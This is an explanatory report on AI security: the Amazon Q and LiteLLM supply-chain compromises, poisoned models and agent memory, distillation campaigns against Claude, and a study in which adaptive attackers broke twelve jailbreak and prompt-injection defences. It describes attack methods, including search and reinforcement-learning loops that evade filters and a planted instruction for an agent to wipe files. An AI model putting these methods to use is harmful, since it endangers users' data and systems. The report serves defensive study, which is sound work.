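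AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the outsider got in through a GitHub token, a credential that lets software act on a repository. The automated system that built the extension held the token, which had broader permissions than it should have. The outsider used it to add malicious code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0, which AWS distributed as an official update.

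The added code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, which can run commands on the programmer's machine. According to press reports at the time, the agent was to be instructed to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources, although AWS did not describe the instruction in its bulletin. The code would have passed this instruction to the agent as a direct request, so the attack, unlike EchoLeak, did not depend on the agent mistaking text in a document for an instruction.

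AWS concluded that a syntax error prevented the malicious code from changing any customer's system. The vulnerability record, reproduced in *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, adds that the code did run when a user started the extension, but the error made its call to the agent fail. The attacker's mistake therefore protected customers after AWS's own controls had failed. AWS's conclusion is easier to check than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can examine the code.

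AWS's first announcement, on 23 July, said that security researchers had reported the change. AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, deleted the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0 to prevent further installations. Microsoft had been able to fix Copilot on its own servers, but AWS could not repair every copy that way. It told customers to remove 1.84.0 and update, and to do the same with copies that other programmers had adapted. It also published the file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, so that customers could identify the bad release.

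AWS first announced that someone had "attempted" a code change and that no users were affected. Two days later it revised the announcement to say that the malicious code had gone out with the extension. A customer who read only the first version might reasonably have thought that the code never left the repository. The flaw received a medium severity score, 4.0 or 5.1 out of 10 depending on the version of the scoring system. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Those ratings are fair for broken code, but they understate how serious the failure in the release process was.

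### LiteLLM: a compromise that worked

The malicious code did work in a similar attack on LiteLLM in March 2026. LiteLLM is a gateway that lets programs call hundreds of language models, so it may hold keys to several AI services. Developers often install it from PyPI, the public index of Python software. Attackers exploited Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing releases, and obtained a token that let them publish under LiteLLM's name. According to the advisory circulated by Openwall (2026), two versions contained code to steal credentials, and that code also installed a backdoor.

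The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to a timeline by the security company Integrity360. Researchers at another company, FutureSearch, noticed at 11:48, when a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until their system crashed. They posted a warning on GitHub, but the attackers flooded the discussion with spam and used the maintainers' stolen accounts to close it. For a while the attackers controlled the page where victims would look for help, which is a good reason for a vendor to have a second channel for warnings.

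The sources differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for the English health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the first upload, and Integrity360 gives the same time. A company that installed LiteLLM at noon would be exposed only if the longer period is correct. It can find out by checking which version it installed, since the two affected version numbers are the same in all the sources.

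LiteLLM paused new releases, checked its previous 20 versions, had an outside firm review that work, and published hashes of the releases it considered safe. Customers who used its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were unaffected because the image specified exact component versions and did not use the bad versions.

### Recovering from poisoning

Removing a bad extension is simpler than removing something a model has learned. The Coalition for Secure AI, an open industry project under the standards body OASIS, adapts NIST's response cycle to this problem in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework advises responders to copy the evidence before they contain the attack. This evidence includes the model's weights, the logs and the state of any database the model searches. Otherwise the clean-up may destroy the only record of how the poison got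 in. The repair then depends on where the poison is.

If the problem is in the model, the framework recommends rolling back to an earlier secure version or retraining from a trusted starting point. A rollback works well when a deployer has fine-tuned a model on bad examples and kept the original. It does not remove a backdoor from pretraining, because every version built on that base model may contain it. The deployer would have to switch to an unrelated model while the developer removed the poisoned documents and retrained, at great expense.

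The developer would also have to find the documents. The coalition's sample procedure for poisoned training data consists only of scanning for anomalies and having a person review the results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives reason to doubt such scans. It tested three anomaly detectors on poisoned fine-tuning examples that read like normal ones, and they mostly caught none. The best score was 0.378, where 1 means catching every poisoned example with no false alarms.

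Attackers can also poison an agent's memory, the notes that some agents keep between conversations. In one attack described in the framework, an ordinary user asks a medical agent questions that lead it to store false reasoning about a patient. The agent later retrieves that reasoning when someone else asks about the same patient. Responders block access to the affected part of the memory, isolate the session and compare suspicious entries with earlier legitimate ones. They then delete or relabel the bad entries, and reset or retrain the agent if its planning has changed. Wiping the whole memory would be safer but would delete everything useful in it.

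Poisoned data in a retrieval database, like the one Copilot searches, is probably the easiest kind to remove because the model hasn't changed. Responders first take the suspect item out of the search index so the system cannot retrieve it. People then review and correct the item, and the team rebuilds the index from approved items. This requires clean originals, so an organisation that kept only the index would struggle to rebuild it.

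The framework calls for tests before the system returns to service, including attempts to repeat the attack. These tests are useful when responders know the trigger, but otherwise a normal result is little evidence that the model is clean. On standard tests, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on average, and the clean model scored 58.3%.

### Why deployers need the version number

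Since tests may not reveal a backdoor, a deployer often has to rely on records of what it ran. The Coalition for Secure AI wants organisations to keep an inventory of their models, datasets and software components, and to log the model's name and version with each request. It also wants them to decide in advance how quickly they must disclose a compromise in their AI supply chain. A company can tell that it installed a malicious release, such as version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM, only if it recorded which version it installed and someone has announced that the version was malicious.

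The warning also has to reach people who aren't the vendor's direct customers. In *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, the IT department of Middle East Technical University in Turkey passed LiteLLM's two version numbers on to its users. The insurer with the claims assistant might never have heard of LiteLLM, because its tool supplier chose the gateway, so the supplier would have to pass on the warning. Adapted copies are harder to trace, because a model fine-tuned from a poisoned one, or an extension built from Amazon Q's code, may have a new name and a different hash. The host of a model can also replace it without changing the name that customers see, and then only the host can say which version customers used on a given day.

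The version and the dates also determine what a deployer has to do. Someone who ran Amazon Q 1.84.0 only had to update, because the malicious code had never worked. A company that ran LiteLLM 1.82.8 also had to replace every password and key the malware could have reached and check whether anyone had already used them, because updating would not undo a theft.

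## Model copying campaigns and warnings shared among rival developers

Keys to AI services, like those the LiteLLM malware could steal, are useful to people who want a model that its developer won't sell them. Some want to copy the model through distillation, the usual term for model extraction that uses a model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models this way, and by April it was reportedly exchanging warnings with its American rivals.

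### How answers become training data

In distillation, a "teacher" model answers a set of prompts and a "student" model trains on the resulting pairs. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make each token of the teacher's answers more probable. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new prompts much as the teacher would. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The complaint about the 2026 campaigns is that the teacher's owner had not agreed. OpenAI's service agreement, for example, generally bars customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

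Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that had Claude, the teacher model, grade answers against a rubric. Copiers can use those grades as rewards when training a student model by reinforcement learning, which is learning through trial and reward. They also want tens of thousands of practice tasks for that training. Above all, they want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because the student can then learn the intermediate steps.

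A single request reveals little about whether it is part of a copying campaign. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning, as any office worker might. The request becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. A filter that checks one request at a time would miss this pattern, so the developer has to compare requests across accounts. If the people copying the model spread their requests over several developers, each developer sees only part of the pattern.

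### The February accusations

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but companies there can buy access from proxy services that open accounts under false identities. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. It also mixed requests meant to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, many of the accounts may not have stood out by volume.

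DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at less than 1% of the total. Its accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it used data attached to the requests to trace them to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to connect, but the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic tied MiniMax to its campaign through request data and technical infrastructure, then checked the timing against the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

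Traces of named employees are better evidence of who ran a copying campaign than shared internet addresses, because several companies can use the same proxy network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes accounts used by Alibaba that also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. By then Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies.

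| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran a proxy service through a shell company |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
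| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from data vendors |

The periods differ, so the table is a poor way to rank the companies. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba also grew as its investigation continued. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in a June letter that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The September figure works out to about 1.6 million a day.

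### Disputed scale and harm

The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot has denied using distillation to develop its models, according to IBTimes UK. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about Anthropic's later claims, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called a similar White House accusation "pure slander".

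In the Chinese state-run Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at SenseTime. He argues that distillation is a common industry technique and that the accusations are meant to hold back China's AI development. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common, so his first point does not answer the charge of using fake accounts. His second point is harder to dismiss because Anthropic sells a competing product and used the campaigns in its February post to argue for US controls on chip exports. Anthropic did not publish the logs or account records behind its attributions, so outsiders have to take the attributions largely on trust.

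The exchange counts are also only a rough measure of copying. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may have served only to answer the customer. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. However, Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

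It is even harder to tell how much the copying helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's overall role in China's AI industry. A company that collects millions of answers still has to choose among them, train on them and do its own research, so the number of answers doesn't show how much of its progress came from copying.

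Anthropic argues that copying harms the public mainly because the copied model gains dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a copier can leave refusals out of the training data. Anthropic's example is GLM-5.3, whose developer, Zhipu, allegedly copied cyber skills from American models. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that a US government testing centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable openly released model for cyber tasks so far, and that Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass. Neither finding shows how much of the model's cyber skill came from copying.

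### What the developers told one another

Within two weeks, three American developers publicly reported attempts to copy their models. TechInformed reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February, and that Google disclosed attempts on its Gemini models a day later, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. On 23 February, Anthropic said that it was giving technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. It also said that unnamed industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Some companies had therefore already exchanged information privately.

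In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. Anthropic's February post confirms that the company shared warnings but does not mention the Forum, and the Forum's descriptions of its exchange do not mention distillation. It is well established that developers shared warnings and that the Forum had a channel for them, but the claim that they used this channel for distillation rests mainly on Bloomberg's sources.

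The channel began with a voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three classes of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, and members may share details of likely attackers and their methods.
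- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Warnings about distillation are best classed as threat information. A list of suspect payment cards or internet addresses would help another developer find the same network among its own customers without revealing how either company trains its models.

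The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's June testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). The Forum reported in its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had exchanged material including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It did not say how many warnings members had sent, how quickly they sent them, or what anyone changed as a result. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, so regulators do not receive this information through it either.

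### Why these rivals cooperated

Distillation hurts rival developers as well as the one whose model is copied. A model trained on Claude's answers also competes with ChatGPT and Gemini, so OpenAI and Google gain little if only Anthropic is copied. The developers face the same copiers, who move to whichever model is easiest to access. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which Zhipu's employees considered less well protected.

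Developers also have a commercial reason to act together. Distillers pay for much of their access, and Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue by blocking them. A developer that blocks them alone loses that money to a less careful competitor. Stricter checks also annoy honest customers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a general trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access. If all the large developers tighten their checks together, each loses fewer customers to the others.

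Developers could also issue these warnings without admitting much fault. A developer reporting a jailbreak has to say that its own model failed, whereas one reporting distillation can present itself as the victim of fraud. This probably made the warnings easier to send and much easier to publish, but it isn't the whole explanation, since the Forum's members say they share jailbreaks too, and Anthropic's account-opening checks had clearly failed thousands of times.

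Antitrust law was the obvious obstacle to sharing warnings. Competition authorities distrust rivals who exchange information about customers or agree on which ones to refuse, and the suspected copiers were also competitors. If six companies warn one another about a ring using stolen cards, and each then decides for itself whether to ban the ring, they are doing ordinary fraud prevention. An agreement to cut off any start-up whose cheaper models threatened their sales would look like a boycott.

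The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. Its May 2026 issue brief says recipients may use shared information only for listed safety or security purposes, such as detecting threats, improving safeguards and planning incident response. These limits would rule out using a warning to plan prices or products. It is less clear that they resolve antitrust concerns about distillation, because stopping a copier protects a developer's profits whether or not it protects the public. Anthropic's argument about missing safeguards may therefore also matter legally, since it gives developers a reason to cooperate other than market share. Sharing with government agencies raises separate legal questions, which CISA's playbook addresses.

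### Who the warnings miss

The Forum initially limited its exchange to members. In February 2026 it planned a trial with other leading AI companies, and in May it still described wider participation as future work. Its members did not include SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, or the independent services that resell access to many models through one connection. Copiers used these resellers. MeriTalk reported that in a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of spreading their requests across developers, cloud platforms and such resellers to avoid detection.

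That advisory was public, so non-members could use it, but it came more than six months after Anthropic's first post. In April, the White House had promised to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry China's AI labs. Alibaba's alleged campaign ran for about six weeks after the promise, which supports his doubt.

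Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new measures cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. The measures include blocking attempts to extract reasoning and stopping new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and its estimate presumably leaves out any copying it failed to recognise. According to CNN Chile's report on the announcement, Anthropic also said it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

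OpenAI, also a member, disclosed on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July, with related activity across more than 15,000 users. It linked a core group to Moonshot. IBTimes UK, citing reporting by The Information, says that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had looser defences. The claim about Astra comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI had not confirmed it. If it is true, members' warnings were not enough to stop copiers from switching from one member's models to another's.

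Anthropic says the customer conversations that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi forwarded to Claude included names, email addresses, company data and, in some cases, working passwords. Anthropic could see this information, but the customers were using the other companies' services and had no reason to think Claude was involved. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding.

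## An experiment: twelve published defences against adaptive attackers

Anthropic said that no very sophisticated and persistent attacker had yet tried its new defences against copying. Most published defences are similarly untested, because their designers tend to use attacks that other people wrote earlier for other systems. In October 2025, 14 researchers, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection as a determined opponent would. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report that they got past all twelve, most of them more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

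### Four ways to protect a model

Three of the defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted document so that the model keeps following the request. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses an algorithm to find a prompt that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

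Three more defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, change the model itself by training it on examples of attacks, in the hope that it will also learn to resist attacks it has never seen. Circuit Breakers is for jailbreaks and the other two are for prompt injection.

Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models that block text they flag as unsafe, like the classifier that the EchoLeak email got past.

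Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker presumably doesn't know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the document rather than the user.

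### How the attackers adapted

All the attacks used the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the system's reaction, and uses the most promising attempts to write better ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses the model's weights to calculate which token changes would make the desired answer more likely. This works well on image classifiers but is unreliable on text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. The team used it only against RPO.

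In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model wrote a text, received the target's response and a score, and tried again, five times per session. Training then adjusted the attacking model's weights to favour whatever had scored well. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new variants based on earlier attempts and a critic model's comments and marks out of ten, with no change to its weights. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

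The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they did not know which defences it had, if any.

Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its automatic score by repeating a phrase many times, which was not evidence that the defence had failed. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

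### What the attacks achieved

Seven of the defences are easy to compare because the team ran them all with Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a test in which an agent handles simulated email, messages and travel bookings. The "fixed attack" below is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The search column gives the share of 80 scenarios in which the search found a text that worked. The median number of queries is calculated only from those successes.

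| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries needed | AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
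| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The other five did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against RPO, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Reinforcement learning also beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ in every case tested. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the team got past it every time. The model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

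Keeping MELON's design secret helped a little. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacking model had no description of how MELON worked, and in 95% when it had a full one.

The results also depended on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no protection, but their results for Gemini and Llama support this better than their results for GPT-5 Mini do. They believe a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too.

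People did better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded in every one of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The conditions favoured the attackers. In attacks on filters, the search could use the filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing a company could not see. The team also used plenty of computing power, because it was testing whether the defences worked at all, not how much it would cost to break them.

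Google can change Model Armor for all its customers, but a deployer who downloaded one of the other filters has to hear about the results and decide what to do. In the paper's ethics statement, the team says it told the model providers about the contest but doesn't mention telling the defences' designers. Telling the designers privately would probably have achieved little, because they had no ready fix to make before publication.

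### Why a fixed test overstates safety

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how a fixed test can mislead. AgentDojo's standard template never succeeded against it, even with no defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A useless filter in front of GPT-5 Mini would therefore have got a perfect score on the standard test.

This is partly because developers train models on known attacks, so a published template soon stops working. An attacker then needs only one replacement that works.

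A fixed test may also give each attack only one try. If an attack succeeds with probability p, and n attempts are independent of one another, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1% and n is 100, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In one scenario of the human contest, MELON reduced the share of submissions that succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. At that lower rate, 500 independent submissions would still give the attackers an 87% chance of at least one success.

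Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that ignores a text once will often ignore it again, so repeating it adds little. Some targets are also harder than others. Suppose that attacks succeed on 10% of attempts in one scenario out of ten and never succeed in the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker has broken only about 10% of them, far below 63%. However, an attacker who improves the text after every failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, and may do better than the formula predicts.

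Figures from Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for developers, show the first effect. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The formula would give 38% and 99%, which is close for ten attempts but much too high for 100, probably because some of Gray Swan's test cases were much harder to break than others.

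### Two public competitions

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack AI agents. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded and that participants made every model break every kind of rule they targeted. Indirect injections succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks. One attack per rule broke 20% to 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and ten per rule broke almost all of them on most models.

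*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which a participant's text had to make an agent do something harmful and also leave no sign of it in the agent's answer to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 3.2% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of all attempts, including clumsy ones, so they are much lower than the shares of scenarios that Nasr and colleagues eventually broke.

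For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of ideas. But the successes were spread unevenly across scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had divided those attempts evenly, and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30.

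The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and most of the models ran with reasoning turned off. But each attack had only one turn to work. Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of that kind.

Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One attack template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

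This affects who should be told about an attack. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on openly released ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes for AI security. The attacks on Claude were among the most likely to work on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI did not get them from the organisers and would have to get them from Anthropic or one of the institutes.

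### Success rates in 2026

Developers report their own tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's cards give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts and different kinds of work. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

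Three months later, an adaptive attack on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to another VentureBeat report. The attacking tool may have improved, or the coding environment may have been less restricted, so the newer model may not have been any weaker.

The results for Opus 5, released in July, were much better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card, which gives an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 on a Gray Swan benchmark, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, scored 16.5% within 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0%. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved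 browser-based prompt injection*.

Some of that protection comes from software around the model. With safeguards off, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 3.70% for Opus 5 with extended thinking and 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The ranking of models also depended on the test. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in this one, at 0.93%, but did worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, at 5.9% within 15 attempts.

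An attack success rate of zero deserves particular caution. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that found a rate of 0.00% across 72 scenarios. A researcher then used a targeted attack and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The failure rate for indirect injections was therefore 2.87%, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5, but the Opus figure allows 15 attempts. If 2.87% were the chance of success for each of 15 independent attempts, the attacker would succeed at least once 35% of the time.

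Gray Swan later began publishing its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The figure for Nvidia's openly released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. The 15 attacks are all different, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. An older Gemini had been the most vulnerable model in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, so a developer can evidently improve a great deal.

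Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions. But it also ran both contests and supplied many of the tests in Anthropic's cards. If its methods miss some kinds of attack, most of the figures for current models don't account for them.

### Defences by design

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, because their attack was bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. The best known of these defences is CaMeL (2025), which five of the same researchers had helped to design. CaMeL's designers assume that an attacker will sometimes fool a model that reads untrusted text, and limit what the fooled model can do.

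CaMeL uses two models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no access to tools. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the plan is a Python program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

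The insurer from the first section could use this for its claims assistant. A clerk asks for a reply to a claim, and the privileged model writes a program that extracts the policy number from the claimant's PDF, looks up the policy, drafts a reply and sends it to the address on file. Hidden text in the PDF can't make the assistant email the customer database to a stranger, because the program has no step that does this and the quarantined model can't call the email tool. The text might still make the quarantined model return another customer's policy number, so the insurer also needs a security policy that blocks the lookup unless the record belongs to the claimant.

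If CaMeL's interpreter has no bugs and its policies are right, untrusted text cannot add actions to the plan or send data where the policies forbid it, so the probability p in the formula is zero for those actions. Rewording the attack or repeating it a thousand times doesn't help, because the interpreter doesn't rely on a model's judgement. On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections.

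Opinions differ on how many tasks an agent fails to complete as a result. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss "comparatively modest". Nasr and colleagues write that such defences suit a limited set of tasks and so make an agent noticeably less useful. The loss probably depends on the type of task. An agent can plan a summary of three documents before it opens them, but it has to read an email before it can plan how to "do what my manager asks for in this email". Fixing software is also hard to plan in advance, since each step usually depends on the result of the last. Agents may fail fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code.

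CaMeL also leaves some attacks uncovered. It does not ensure that the information in a document is true, so a claimant's hidden text could still make the quarantined model report a higher repair bill. It treats the user's request as trusted, so it does not protect against a jailbreak or a planted direct request like the one in Amazon Q. Someone also has to write policies strict enough to prevent data leaks but loose enough for the assistant to do its job.

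Microsoft's related defence, FIDES, also tracks where information comes from and is meant to block indirect injections with fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs of this kind, after finding that training alone did not make any of their 13 models immune.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Many defenders do not expect a defence to stop every attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5. These defenders argue that a defence is worth having if it stops careless attackers and hinders skilled ones. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, and regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attacks as long as nobody relies on them alone. Microsoft, for instance, uses spotlighting as one layer among several.

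A defence can still block too much legitimate work to justify the protection it adds, as PIGuard did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It raised the median number of queries for a successful attack from 13 to 46, which is little extra work for someone with an automated tool. It also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A better-tuned filter would presumably block less legitimate work, but it might also stop fewer attacks.

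The argument is stronger for recent models that resist attacks on their own. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully", and the test results mostly support him. OpenAI has gone further in using adaptive attacks during development. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models so that the company can find and fix weaknesses before release. This is close to what Nasr and colleagues would want, since they point out that image classifiers gained real resistance only from training against attacks that kept adapting to the model.

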